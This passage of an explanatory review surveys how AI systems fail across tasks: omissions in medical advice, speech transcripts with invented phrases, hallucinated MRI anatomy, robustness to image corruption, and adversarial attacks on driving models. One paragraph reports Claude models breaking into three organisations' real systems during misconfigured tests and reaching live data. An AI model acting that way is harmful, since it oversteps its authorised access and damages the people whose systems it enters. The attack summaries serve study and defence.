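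These percentages measure potential harm to a patient whose doctor follows the advice and adds nothing. The grading program was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might provide without a reminder. The risk in a clinic is probably lower, by an amount that depends on the doctor.

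Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations from the model and still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. A plan can therefore have omissions even when the model's answer is complete.

*IatroBench* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses and scored six language models separately on harm by omission and harm by commission. The table shows four of the models, and higher scores are worse.

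| Model | Harm by omission | Harm by commission |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.2 would rank far ahead of Mistral Large if a test counted only bad advice, but behind it if the test counted only missing advice. Opus's ranking deserves some caution because Opus also graded the answers. This matters less for the main result, that omissions created more potential harm than bad advice, because the gap is large for most of the models.

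### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, generates a transcript piece by piece and can continue when there is nothing to transcribe. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38 per cent, or roughly 50, were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence or claimed a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the 2024 researchers found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, so people who have to search for words are at greater risk.

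Word error rate, the usual measure for transcripts, hides this problem. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 1,000-word consultation, an invented 10-word sentence raises the rate by only one percentage point, even if the sentence names a drug. The rate can't be calculated for a silent recording, because the number of words spoken is zero.

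Researchers play clips without speech and count how often a system produces text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) did this before and after adjusting Whisper's internal signals in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested its new model and several systems newer than Whisper on noise.

| Test reported in | System | Clips with invented text |
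|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3, adjusted | 27.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | 29.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | The new model | 4.5% |

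The same version of Whisper produced text for 40 per cent of the clips in one test and 87 per cent in another, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds. The later systems can't be ranked against Whisper on these numbers, but they clearly still invent speech. The new model did much better, though its developers also built the test. Noise gives a transcription system little usable information, as a blurred picture does for a captioning system.

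*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that Whisper's faults can spread to models that other developers train on its transcripts. But according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), one such model, Distil-Whisper, produces less invented text than Whisper on long recordings. *Calm-Whisper* reduced invented text on clips without speech by more than 80 per cent while maintaining accuracy on real speech.

An invented phrase in the subtitles at the end of a home video is harmless, but an AI medical scribe writes the clinical note from the transcript. If the speech recogniser invents a drug during a pause, the language model may accurately summarise the transcript and include the drug in the note. Comparing the note with the transcript would then not reveal the error.

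### Scans with added or missing anatomy

A complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026). Scanners therefore take only some of the measurements, and software reconstructs the image from them. When a neural network does this, it fills the gaps with patterns from its training images. The paper reproduces two published examples in which the software added a fold to the surface of a brain and removed the signs of a torn cartilage in a knee. Granstedt and colleagues cite a clinical case in which reconstruction inserted cartilage damage that did not exist.

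Better training can't entirely prevent this. Let f(x) stand for the measurements that the scanner takes of a body x, and let d be a small tumour. If

f(x) = f(x + d)

the software receives the same measurements with and without the tumour, so it has to return the same picture for both patients. That picture is wrong for at least one of them. For example, suppose a scanner measures only the total brightness of two neighbouring points and gets 10. Healthy tissue might be 5 and 5, and a tumour might make the points 2 and 8. A network that has seen mostly healthy patients will probably return 5 and 5.

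*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrated the effect on brain scans. The researchers added details, including a cyst and a mass, that hardly changed the simulated measurements. The reconstructions generally resembled the original brains, so the added details would have been lost. The researchers leave open whether the altered brains were anatomically realistic, so the test shows how details can be lost but doesn't estimate how often doctors would miss a real mass.

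Measures of image quality often fail to reveal such changes because they average over the whole picture. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a complete scan, and flags those that differ too much at intermediate levels of detail. The table shows the results for four brain scans, divided into 196 patches.

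| Method | Measurements used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional calculation | Almost all | 1.0% |
| Conventional calculation | Half | 11.2% |
| Conventional calculation | A third | 30.6% |
| U-Net, a neural network | A third | 21.9% |
| PLS-TV, a method without a neural network | A third | 21.4% |

With a third of the measurements, the network produced fewer flagged patches than the conventional calculation, but far more than a complete scan. The method without a neural network had about the same rate as the network, which suggests that the missing measurements are a large part of the problem. The network's image looks cleaner than the conventional one, so a radiologist has less reason to distrust it.

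Kc and colleagues also tested networks that sharpen computed tomography (CT) scans. One network turned a single loop of bowel into two and added a spot that looked like plaque. In another place it made fat look like air, which radiologists search for because misplaced air can be a sign of serious illness. A newer network scored higher on image quality, but the number of flagged patches rose from 787 to 901 out of 12,032. Some of the increase may be false alarms by the flagging method, but a hospital that chose by image quality could have bought the network that adds more false content.

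The comparison needs a complete scan of the same patient, so it can help a hospital choose software but can't check the scan of a patient who has only had the shorter scan. People who sharpen holiday photographs don't need such a check, because a few invented leaves on a distant tree may make the picture look better.

### When the output is an action

A doctor can correct a draft note before signing it, but a system may carry out a generated command or driving path before anyone has read it. An invention might be a command to delete a folder that the user never mentioned. An omission might be a missing backup at the start of a sequence of commands, or a missing stop at a pedestrian crossing in a driving path. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody has time to read a description of its path and approve it.

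In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The first incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

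In everyday uses too, an error is easier to correct before the model's output is sent. If a model drafts a party invitation with the wrong date, the host can fix it before anyone sees it. If the model also sends the invitation, the host has to send a correction to all 50 guests, which is a nuisance but solves the problem. A password leak is harder to put right, because the organisation has to replace the passwords and then find out what else the intruder reached.

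## The same degraded input across tasks

If dirt on a car's camera lens blurs the view of a junction, every model that uses the picture receives the same poor input. The resulting errors depend on what each model has to output. A classifier must output one of its labels however unclear the picture is, whereas a detector can output nothing. The table lists errors that engineers could expect from three kinds of disturbance.

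| Task type | Blur | Noise | Snow, if the training pictures had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | "30" on a speed-limit sign read as "80" | Label flips between frames | Half-covered stop sign gets the wrong label |
| Detection | Distant pedestrian's score falls below the threshold | Boxes come and go | Pile of snow boxed as a car |
| Regression | Distance drifts towards the average in the training data | Distance jumps between frames | Distance is consistently too long or too short |
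| Segmentation | Edges shift and thin poles disappear | Specks of the wrong class | Road and pavement merge |
| Generation | Description adds details that are usual at junctions | Description omits small objects | Description mentions lane markings that the snow covers |

Regression estimates drift towards the mean when a picture is unclear because the model was trained on squared error. If the average distance in the training data is 40 metres and the car ahead is 10 metres away, the estimate becomes too high and braking may start late. If the car ahead is 80 metres away, the estimate becomes too low, which is less dangerous.

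One early example matches the prediction for detection. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) ran a detector on a picture of a dragon. The detector labelled the dragon as a bird, but missed it altogether after they added artificial snow. Larger tests mostly report overall scores, which are better evidence of how much a disturbance worsens a model's performance than of which errors it causes.

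### Satellite pictures under twelve corruptions

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks on satellite and aerial images. It gave each of several backbones (a backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features) separate output heads for scene classification, segmentation and detection, but included no regression task. It then applied twelve corruptions, including haze, cloud, blur, noise and rotation, at five strengths each.

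The table shows the scores of two backbones before and after two of the corruptions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes.

| Backbone and corruption | Classification (accuracy) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleMAE, motion blur | 75.75 → 17.49 | 68.92 → 64.49 | 70.20 → 63.08 |
| ScaleMAE, salt-and-pepper noise | 75.75 → 47.27 | 68.92 → 52.12 | 70.20 → 60.50 |
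| SatMAE, motion blur | 72.05 → 63.85 | 59.51 → 57.52 | 62.30 → 56.92 |
| SatMAE, salt-and-pepper noise | 72.05 → 70.45 | 59.51 → 36.07 | 62.30 → 53.76 |

The most fragile task differed from case to case. Motion blur ruined ScaleMAE's classification but lowered its segmentation score by only 4 points. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered SatMAE's classification score by less than 2 points but its segmentation score by 23.

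The best backbone also depended on the task. Across all twelve corruptions, ScaleMAE had the lowest average classification score of any model tested (50.3) but the highest average segmentation score (60.0), so a team that chose its segmentation backbone by classification robustness would have rejected the best one.

Li and colleagues think this comes from how the backbones were trained. ScaleMAE and SatMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which probably teaches them fine detail that corruption easily destroys. RemoteCLIP learned by matching images to captions, which depends more on overall meaning. The large version of RemoteCLIP lost an average of 5.1 points in classification, while ScaleMAE lost 25.5. The gap almost disappeared in detection, where they lost 6.2 and 7.0 points.

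### Why the drops don't rank the harm

Motion blur lowered ScaleMAE's score 13 times as much in classification as in segmentation, but this ratio may not reflect how much more the blur damaged classification, because the tasks used different images, metrics and output heads.

The images were 256 pixels wide for classification, 512 for segmentation and 800 for detection, but the researchers set the blur in pixels, not as a share of image width. A 10-pixel blur therefore covers 3.9 per cent of the width in classification but only 1.3 per cent in detection. Classification, which had the largest drop, also had the strongest blur relative to image size.

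The content of the pictures matters too, even when the task stays the same. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a common detector, under 15 types of image corruption. On clean images, it scored almost the same for everyday photographs (36.3) and street scenes (36.4), by the same measure. Under corruption, it kept 50 per cent of its score on the photographs but only 33 per cent on the street scenes, which contain many small objects.

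Accuracy and IoU also respond differently. In classification, a small change in the features can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and accuracy then counts the whole image as an error. The same change in segmentation might move the edge of a field by a few pixels, which hardly affects the IoU.

The classifier was a single layer at the end of the backbone, whereas the segmentation and detection heads also used features from earlier layers, which may have protected them. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ResNet-18 network, features that stay stable under corruption become scarcer in deeper layers. ScaleMAE has a different design, so this explanation for its drop is plausible but not established.

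Even in a perfectly matched test, losing a point of accuracy would not necessarily do the same harm as losing a point of IoU. Suppose rescuers use satellite pictures after a flood to find passable roads. If blur makes a classifier label most towns "farmland", somebody will probably notice and stop using it. If a segmentation model loses 4 points because it fills in the gaps where water has washed roads away, the map still looks right, and rescuers may send an ambulance down a road that no longer exists. For somebody choosing aerial pictures for a calendar, the wrong labels would be the bigger nuisance, because the missing gaps would not matter.

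### Captions, questions and locations

Li and colleagues also tested vision-language models on captioning images, answering questions about them and locating objects from written descriptions. This comparison is cleaner because all three tasks used the same image dataset. They left out rotation, scaling and shifting because these can change what an image shows. The table gives results for Falcon and for a version of GeoChat trained further on this dataset.

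| Model and task | Clean | Average over nine corruptions | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, captions | 61.90 | 58.01 | 51.83 |
| Falcon, questions | 33.27 | 32.73 | 31.55 |
| Falcon, locations | 73.30 | 67.72 | 59.53 |
| GeoChat, captions | 71.26 | 68.15 | 63.87 |
| GeoChat, questions | 75.79 | 74.65 | 72.77 |
| GeoChat, locations | 55.50 | 52.36 | 49.82 |

Question answering lost the fewest points with both models. Li and colleagues see the small drops in the language tasks as a sign of robustness, but one model, LHRS-Bot, may often have guessed from the wording of the question rather than the picture. It answered 35.72 per cent of the questions correctly on clean pictures and exactly the same percentage under seven of the nine corruptions, which would be surprising if its answers depended on details in the pictures.

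The caption scores may hide dangerous errors. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, gave each caption one overall score, which doesn't distinguish fabrications from omissions. A caption of a flooded town could leave out a broken bridge, or describe it as intact, and still match the rest of the scene.

The size of the drop in score on corrupted input is a poor basis for choosing a model. In captioning, RS-LLaVA lost only 1.0 point and Falcon lost 3.9, but Falcon still scored higher on the corrupted input, at 58.0 against 50.3.

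### Larger models

The effect of model size also varied by task. Li and colleagues compared small and large versions of two backbones. The table shows the average number of points each version lost under corruption.

| Task | RemoteCLIP, small | RemoteCLIP, large | GeoRSCLIP, small | GeoRSCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7.89 | 5.13 | 8.25 | 5.59 |
| Segmentation | 5.16 | 6.38 | 5.15 | 7.82 |
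| Detection | 5.54 | 6.21 | 5.47 | 6.42 |

The larger versions lost less in classification and more in the other two tasks, but losing less in those two tasks does not make the smaller versions safer. In detection, the large RemoteCLIP averaged 64.0 under corruption, against 54.9 for the small version, because it started about 10 points higher and each lost about 9 per cent of its clean score.

Noise in segmentation was an exception. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the small RemoteCLIP scored 46.9 and the large one 39.0, although the large one was better on clean pictures. The reason may be how the models divide a picture rather than their size. The small versions use squares 32 pixels wide and the large ones use squares 14 pixels wide, and larger squares may average out more of the noise.

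### Worst-case scores

Li and colleagues define a model's drop for classification as

drop = accuracy on clean pictures − average accuracy over the corruptions

and use mIoU or mAP in place of accuracy for other tasks. The averages in their results give all the corruptions equal weight, but a real system meets some of them far more often than others. Suppose a drone's pictures are 80 per cent clear, 15 per cent hazy and 5 per cent blurred by movement. The large GeoRSCLIP classifier scored 97.4, 96.0 and 71.0 per cent in these conditions, which gives an overall accuracy of 95.9 per cent. That looks like a small loss, but the blurred pictures, one in 20, would cause about 35 per cent of all the errors.

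*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) instead reports each model's worst case, which is its lowest score under any corruption at the third of five strengths. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, in 6,139 evaluations that included deliberate attacks as well as corruptions. Reporting the worst case reveals a weakness that a good average hides, but it treats a rare corruption the same as a common one.

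Newer models scored higher on clean pictures, but their robustness had not improved at the same rate. Among detectors, a higher clean score still went with a higher worst-case score. These findings are compatible. If one detector scores 40 on clean pictures and 10 in its worst case, and its successor scores 60 and 15, the successor is better in both conditions, but the gap between clean and worst-case scores has grown from 30 points to 45.

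All the detectors had very low worst-case scores. They did reasonably well under most corruptions but failed almost completely under realistic versions of motion blur and fog that account for scene depth. The segmentation models were not tested on these harder versions, so their higher worst-case scores don't show that segmentation is more robust.

Models with transformer backbones, a newer design than convolutional networks, were more robust to corrupted input in both tasks. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect, and the researchers consider architecture more important.

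The 2019 results also suggest that a detector's robustness depends on its backbone. Michaelis and colleagues tested five detectors with different heads and the same backbone, and all five kept between 49.7 and 50.2 per cent of their clean score under corruption. Versions of Faster R-CNN with stronger backbones kept up to 56.6 per cent. Adding training images repainted in various artists' styles also made detectors more robust, probably because they learned to rely less on texture.

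Yang and colleagues developed a method that trains the backbone to favour stable features, and report gains in classification, detection and segmentation. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the method lowered a measure of error on corrupted images from 78.1 to 75.3, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.7 to 74.5 per cent.

### Artificial and real bad weather

Nearly all these tests used software to add the fog, snow or blur. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked whether this is a fair substitute for real conditions. For segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they compared scores under artificial corruptions with scores on real pictures taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

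| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four together | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models overall. This seems fair for snow but too generous for fog and night. Scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog, going by the squared correlation. Artificial frost, which overlays the scene with a partly transparent picture of frost, predicts scores in real fog better than artificial fog does.

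A high correlation also shows only that the models rank in a similar order. If every model lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a team that relied on the artificial test would greatly underestimate the danger. A developer choosing a model to tag holiday photographs can mostly rely on the ranking, but a car maker deciding whether the system can drive in snow needs the actual error rates.

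The study covers only segmentation. For detection, Michaelis and colleagues reported that robustness to artificial corruptions was accompanied by robustness to more natural rain, snow and fog, but the fog in their test was also computer-generated.

### Faulty training labels

A dirty lens affects a model only until someone cleans it, but faulty training labels do more lasting harm, because they can cause errors even on clear images. The effect again depends on the task. If annotators leave out half-hidden pedestrians, a detector learns to ignore them. If a badly adjusted laser made every training distance 5 per cent too long, a regression model will overestimate distances by about 5 per cent. In classification, faulty labels contributed to the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model.

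Testing may not reveal the problem if the test labels have the same fault. When both sets of distances are 5 per cent too long, the model's measured error can be close to zero.

*What Breaks Scribble-Supervised Segmentation?* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines faulty labels in segmentation. To save work, annotators can draw a few strokes on each object instead of outlining it. The training method spreads those labels to the surrounding pixels, so an error in a stroke can spread too. The researchers altered the strokes in the training data in several ways, trained a new model each time, and tested it against correct, complete masks. The table shows the average mIoU of five training runs. With unaltered strokes, it was 70.08.

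| Change to the strokes | Mildest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 65.04 | 7.96 | 1.46 |
| Shifted | 64.03 | 46.03 | 35.57 |
| Rotated | 59.66 | 54.94 | 52.20 |
| Shortened | 69.83 | 68.77 | 63.24 |

At the strongest setting, giving strokes the wrong class reduced performance far more than shifting them, and shortening them had little effect. Wu, Wen and colleagues repeated this comparison with other training methods, another backbone and computer-generated strokes. Wrong classes and shifts caused the two largest drops every time.

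The settings are not equally severe, however. At the strongest one, only about 8 per cent of the labelled pixels kept their original class, so the model's failure is unsurprising. The number of altered pixels is a partial measure of severity. Relabelling the strokes did more harm than shifting them, even though it changed the labels of only 2.9 per cent of all pixels, compared with 4.2 per cent for shifting. This supports the finding that a wrong class is worse than a wrong position, at least when errors are common.

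At the mildest setting, rotated strokes did the most damage and wrong classes came third. This order may depend on the training method and the strokes, because wrong classes already did the most damage at this setting with another training method and with the computer-generated strokes.

The mild settings may be closer to ordinary annotation. Wu, Wen and colleagues first compared the hand labels on 12,031 pictures with complete masks. They found some disagreement about an object's class in 12.9 per cent of the pictures and signs of misplaced strokes in 15.2 per cent. These figures come from an automatic screen, and the researchers do not treat them as error rates. Very few pixels can also be enough for a picture to count as faulty. In 60 per cent of pictures, a stroke meant for an object touched the background, but the pixels involved were only 3 per cent of the stroke pixels checked.

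A team checking its training labels should look first for the confusions that would do the most harm in its own system, such as people labelled as road in a car's training data. Confusing cats with dogs may have no effect on an app that only cuts animals out of photographs.

### How to run a test across tasks

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by using one set of images labelled for every task, such as driving footage labelled with signs, bounding boxes, distances and road areas. They should degrade each image once and give the same file to every model. Blur strength is better set as a share of the image's width than in pixels. They should also include images taken in real fog and darkness, since the artificial versions are poor substitutes.

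Each task therefore needs its own measure of harm, such as those described for detection and segmentation. The table suggests what to count in a car, compared with a holiday photo app.

| Task type | Count in the car | Count in the photo app |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Signs confused with ones that require a different action | Wrong labels of any kind |
| Detection | Missed people in the car's path, and needless braking | People missing from an album |
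| Regression | Distances that are too long, by range | Average error in the estimated age of a photograph |
| Segmentation | Obstacles labelled as road | Visibly ragged cut-outs |
| Generation | Invented and omitted hazards, separately | Captions that users rewrite |

Comparing each degraded picture with its clean original shows which errors are new. Suppose a detector finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians in clean pictures and 940 in blurred ones, a fall in recall of 4 percentage points. The car may drive exactly as before if the 40 additional misses are all distant people on the pavement, but if 20 are close and in its path, the blur has created 20 situations in which the car might not brake.

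Testing at several levels of blur shows the level at which a detector starts to miss pedestrians. Engineers should also test on video and record the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector misses each pedestrian, because a dirty lens blurs every frame, so misses can persist from one frame to the next.

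## Deliberately altered inputs across tasks

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err, unlike a camera image degraded by rain or dirt. The alteration can be too faint for people to notice or as obvious as a sticker on a road sign. Attackers look for the change that does the most damage, so a model that copes with random noise may still fail against them. Tests such as SemSegBench and DetecBench include attacks as well as blur and noise.

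Attackers who know a model's parameters can tailor an altered input to that model. Those who don't know them can tailor the input to a similar model, then try it on the real one. The second method is the more realistic threat to a car on sale, because manufacturers usually keep their models secret.

### What counts as a successful attack

| Task type | Success against the model | Possible result in a car | Possible result in a low-stakes use |
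|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The label changes | The car treats a red light as green | A photo app files a cat under "dogs" |
| Detection | An object vanishes, or an invented one appears | The car hits an obstacle or brakes for nothing | A bird count is off by one |
| Regression | The number moves past a set limit | The car steers out of its lane | A download takes longer than predicted |
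| Segmentation | A region gets the wrong class | The planner treats pavement as road | A video call blurs the speaker's ear |
| Generation | The text contains something unwanted or omits something important | A description leaves out a pedestrian | A holiday caption makes no sense |

A label either changes or doesn't, but almost any alteration moves a number slightly. Researchers therefore set a limit δ and count an attack on a regression model as successful if

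|m(x + τ) − m(x)| > δ

Here m(x) is the model's output for picture x, and τ is the alteration. The formula compares the new output with the old one, not with the right answer, so an attack that happened to correct a wrong steering angle could count as a success.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the limit above which a steering change counts as an error. In *UniAda*, published in a journal in 2024 and as a preprint in April 2026, Zhang, Keung and colleagues attacked a driving model called CILRS with altered pictures. The alterations moved its steering by more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3 per cent of pictures, but by more than 28 degrees in only 45.4 per cent. A more useful limit would be the angle at which the car leaves its lane before anything corrects it.

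### Attacks on steering models

An early study, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019), tested the same kind of attack on two steering tasks, and the effects took different forms. Some networks classified the direction as left, straight or right, and a similar network predicted the steering angle. With full knowledge of the classifiers, the researchers could change any predicted direction into any other. In the regression test, the attack raised the squared error more than twentyfold on 10 of 100 images, and 69-fold at worst.

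Those increases may be less dangerous than they sound. The median increase was 2.4-fold, and squaring the error exaggerates the change. A twentyfold rise in squared error means the error in the angle grew about 4.5 times, for example from 0.5 degrees to 2.2. In the example Chernikova and colleagues illustrate, the steering moved 2 degrees, from 4.25 degrees left to 2.25 degrees left. Their classifiers counted anything beyond 3.75 degrees as a turn, so the same shift would change the label from "left" to "straight", a complete success for the attack.

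Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the model. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tests five attacks on three steering models. With full knowledge of the model, four of the attacks succeeded about 98 per cent of the time and the fifth 36 per cent. Without full knowledge, the average success rate was about 4 per cent.

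*UniAda* extended such attacks to models that output both steering and acceleration. In tests on 14 short driving videos, Zhang and colleagues applied the same alteration to every frame of a video, aiming to make the car turn right and speed up. The table gives the average change in steering and acceleration in the intended direction.

| Model | Videos | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
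| CILR | 7 simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

In one simulated video where the car stops for a pedestrian, the alteration changed CILRS's steering by an average of 39.9 degrees and raised its speed output by 22.9 kilometres per hour. A test of steering alone would miss the speed error, which could be fatal even if the steering were perfect.

The errors on real videos may be smaller because they came from a different model, MotionTransformer, which also takes in a map of motion in the picture that the attack left unchanged. The smaller errors therefore do not show that real roads are safer.

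The scores also reflect the attacker's aim more than the danger to passengers. An older attack, DeepManeuver, was meant to make MotionTransformer steer right but made it steer left in four of the seven real videos. Because leftward errors count as negative, its average was only 0.61 degrees. If direction is ignored, the average is 2.75 degrees. A safety engineer should count errors in both directions, since a car can leave its lane on either side.

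Finally, a recorded video doesn't change in response to the steering. On a road, if the car turned right, its camera would capture a different picture a moment later, and the model might correct the error or make it worse. A closed-loop test, in which the car's movements determine its next picture, can show which. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues run this kind of test in a simulator, with attacks that blur or distort the camera picture or add ghost objects to it.

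### Robust classifiers and fragile detectors

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested whether a backbone that resists attacks in classification also resists them in detection. They compared eight backbones of the same size, seven trained on unlabelled images (self-supervised learning) and one on labelled images. They kept each backbone fixed and trained a new output head for each task. The table shows results for four of the eight before and after attack.

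| Backbone | Classification (accuracy) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| Trained with labels | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |

MoCoV3 was the most robust of the eight backbones in classification, but in detection it did barely better than the backbone trained with labels. SwAV lost the largest share of its score in classification but one of the smallest in detection. A team that chose a backbone for its detector by testing attacks on classifiers would have picked MoCoV3 and passed over three better options, including DINO and SwAV.

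Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts added for each task may override any robustness the backbone has. As with blur and noise, the larger performance drops in detection and segmentation don't prove that these tasks are inherently more fragile, because the tests were not matched across tasks.

### From the model to the vehicle

Most of these tests stopped at the model's output, whereas the tracing procedure follows an error through to the vehicle. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that had followed an attack that far. Their search found 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024. They narrowed these to 1,125 by publication venue, then to 30 by title and abstract. They added 20 more through references, read all 50 in full, and kept 21. They rejected papers that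 tested only on recorded data and papers that reported a wrong output but no failure of the vehicle.

The review included only papers that reported a vehicle failure, so it can show how errors lead to accidents but not how often attacks fail. The reduction from 9,748 search results to 21 is not a success rate for attacks, because the search terms were broad enough to match many papers on other subjects, and most of the reduction came from the filter on journals and conferences.

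| Error | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | Usually left its path, and sometimes hit something such as a side wall |
| Missed object | Ran into it, or sped up when it should not have |
| Invented object | Braked suddenly, stopped or changed lane |
| Wrong colour for a traffic light | Ignored the light |
| Wrong decision in a traffic jam | Hit the vehicle in front |

The SlowTrack attack filled the scene with false boxes, which slowed detection and tracking, and the simulated vehicle crashed in 95 per cent of cases. A test that checked only whether the boxes were correct could miss the delay.

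Eighteen of the papers concerned cars and three concerned drones. Only one reported collisions with pedestrians. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues infer from the large number of attacks on detection and tracking that these functions are the most vulnerable. But researchers may have studied them more because many attacks on image models were already available to reuse. Most of the tests used simulators and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, so they show what attacks can do but provide little evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

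### Stop signs in a full driving system

Attacks that hide stop signs had high success rates in tests of detectors alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether these attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed altered signs, placed them at the roadside, filmed them as an approaching car would see them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the signs. They then fed detections at those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls.

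The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 kilometres per hour). The attacks hid the stop sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average, but the car never ran the sign.

The figure of 71 per cent came from an attack on a detector called YOLOv2, and it is misleading.

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
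| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The detector could not find even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, yet five of the nine equally weighted ranges in the average cover those distances. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack had a clear effect only within 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so at that range it could no longer stop in time.

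The tracker keeps an object on its list through a few missed frames. With other detectors, none of the attacks hid the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it before the car had to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. Violations rose from zero to about 70 per cent on average. Against the YOLOv5 detector, the average share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign rose only from 41 to 62 per cent, but violations at 35 miles per hour rose from none to ten in ten runs. At 25 miles per hour, even a further refinement produced only one violation in ten runs. A slower car can brake later, when the sign looks larger and is harder to hide.

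Tracking therefore gives only limited protection, which depends on the tracker's settings and the car's braking. In another test at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 per cent of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after six missed frames, and in 50 per cent when it dropped it after five. Both figures assume gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared. When the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, the same attack caused no violations.

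The simulation may also have made the tracker look better than it is, because it dropped detections at random. If a detector has an independent 60 per cent chance of missing each frame, its chance of missing six particular frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. Real misses cluster, so long gaps are probably more common than in the simulation.

The reassuring result for stop signs did not hold for people. An existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs. Redesigning the attack raised the rate to 82 per cent.

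### Tests on cars people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on the sign recognition in four car models from popular US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made a version of each attack for each of two public detectors. They tested each version on the signs that each car could read, which gave 30 combinations, and did three drives for each. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

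| Car and sign | Combinations that always worked | Does the car remember this sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
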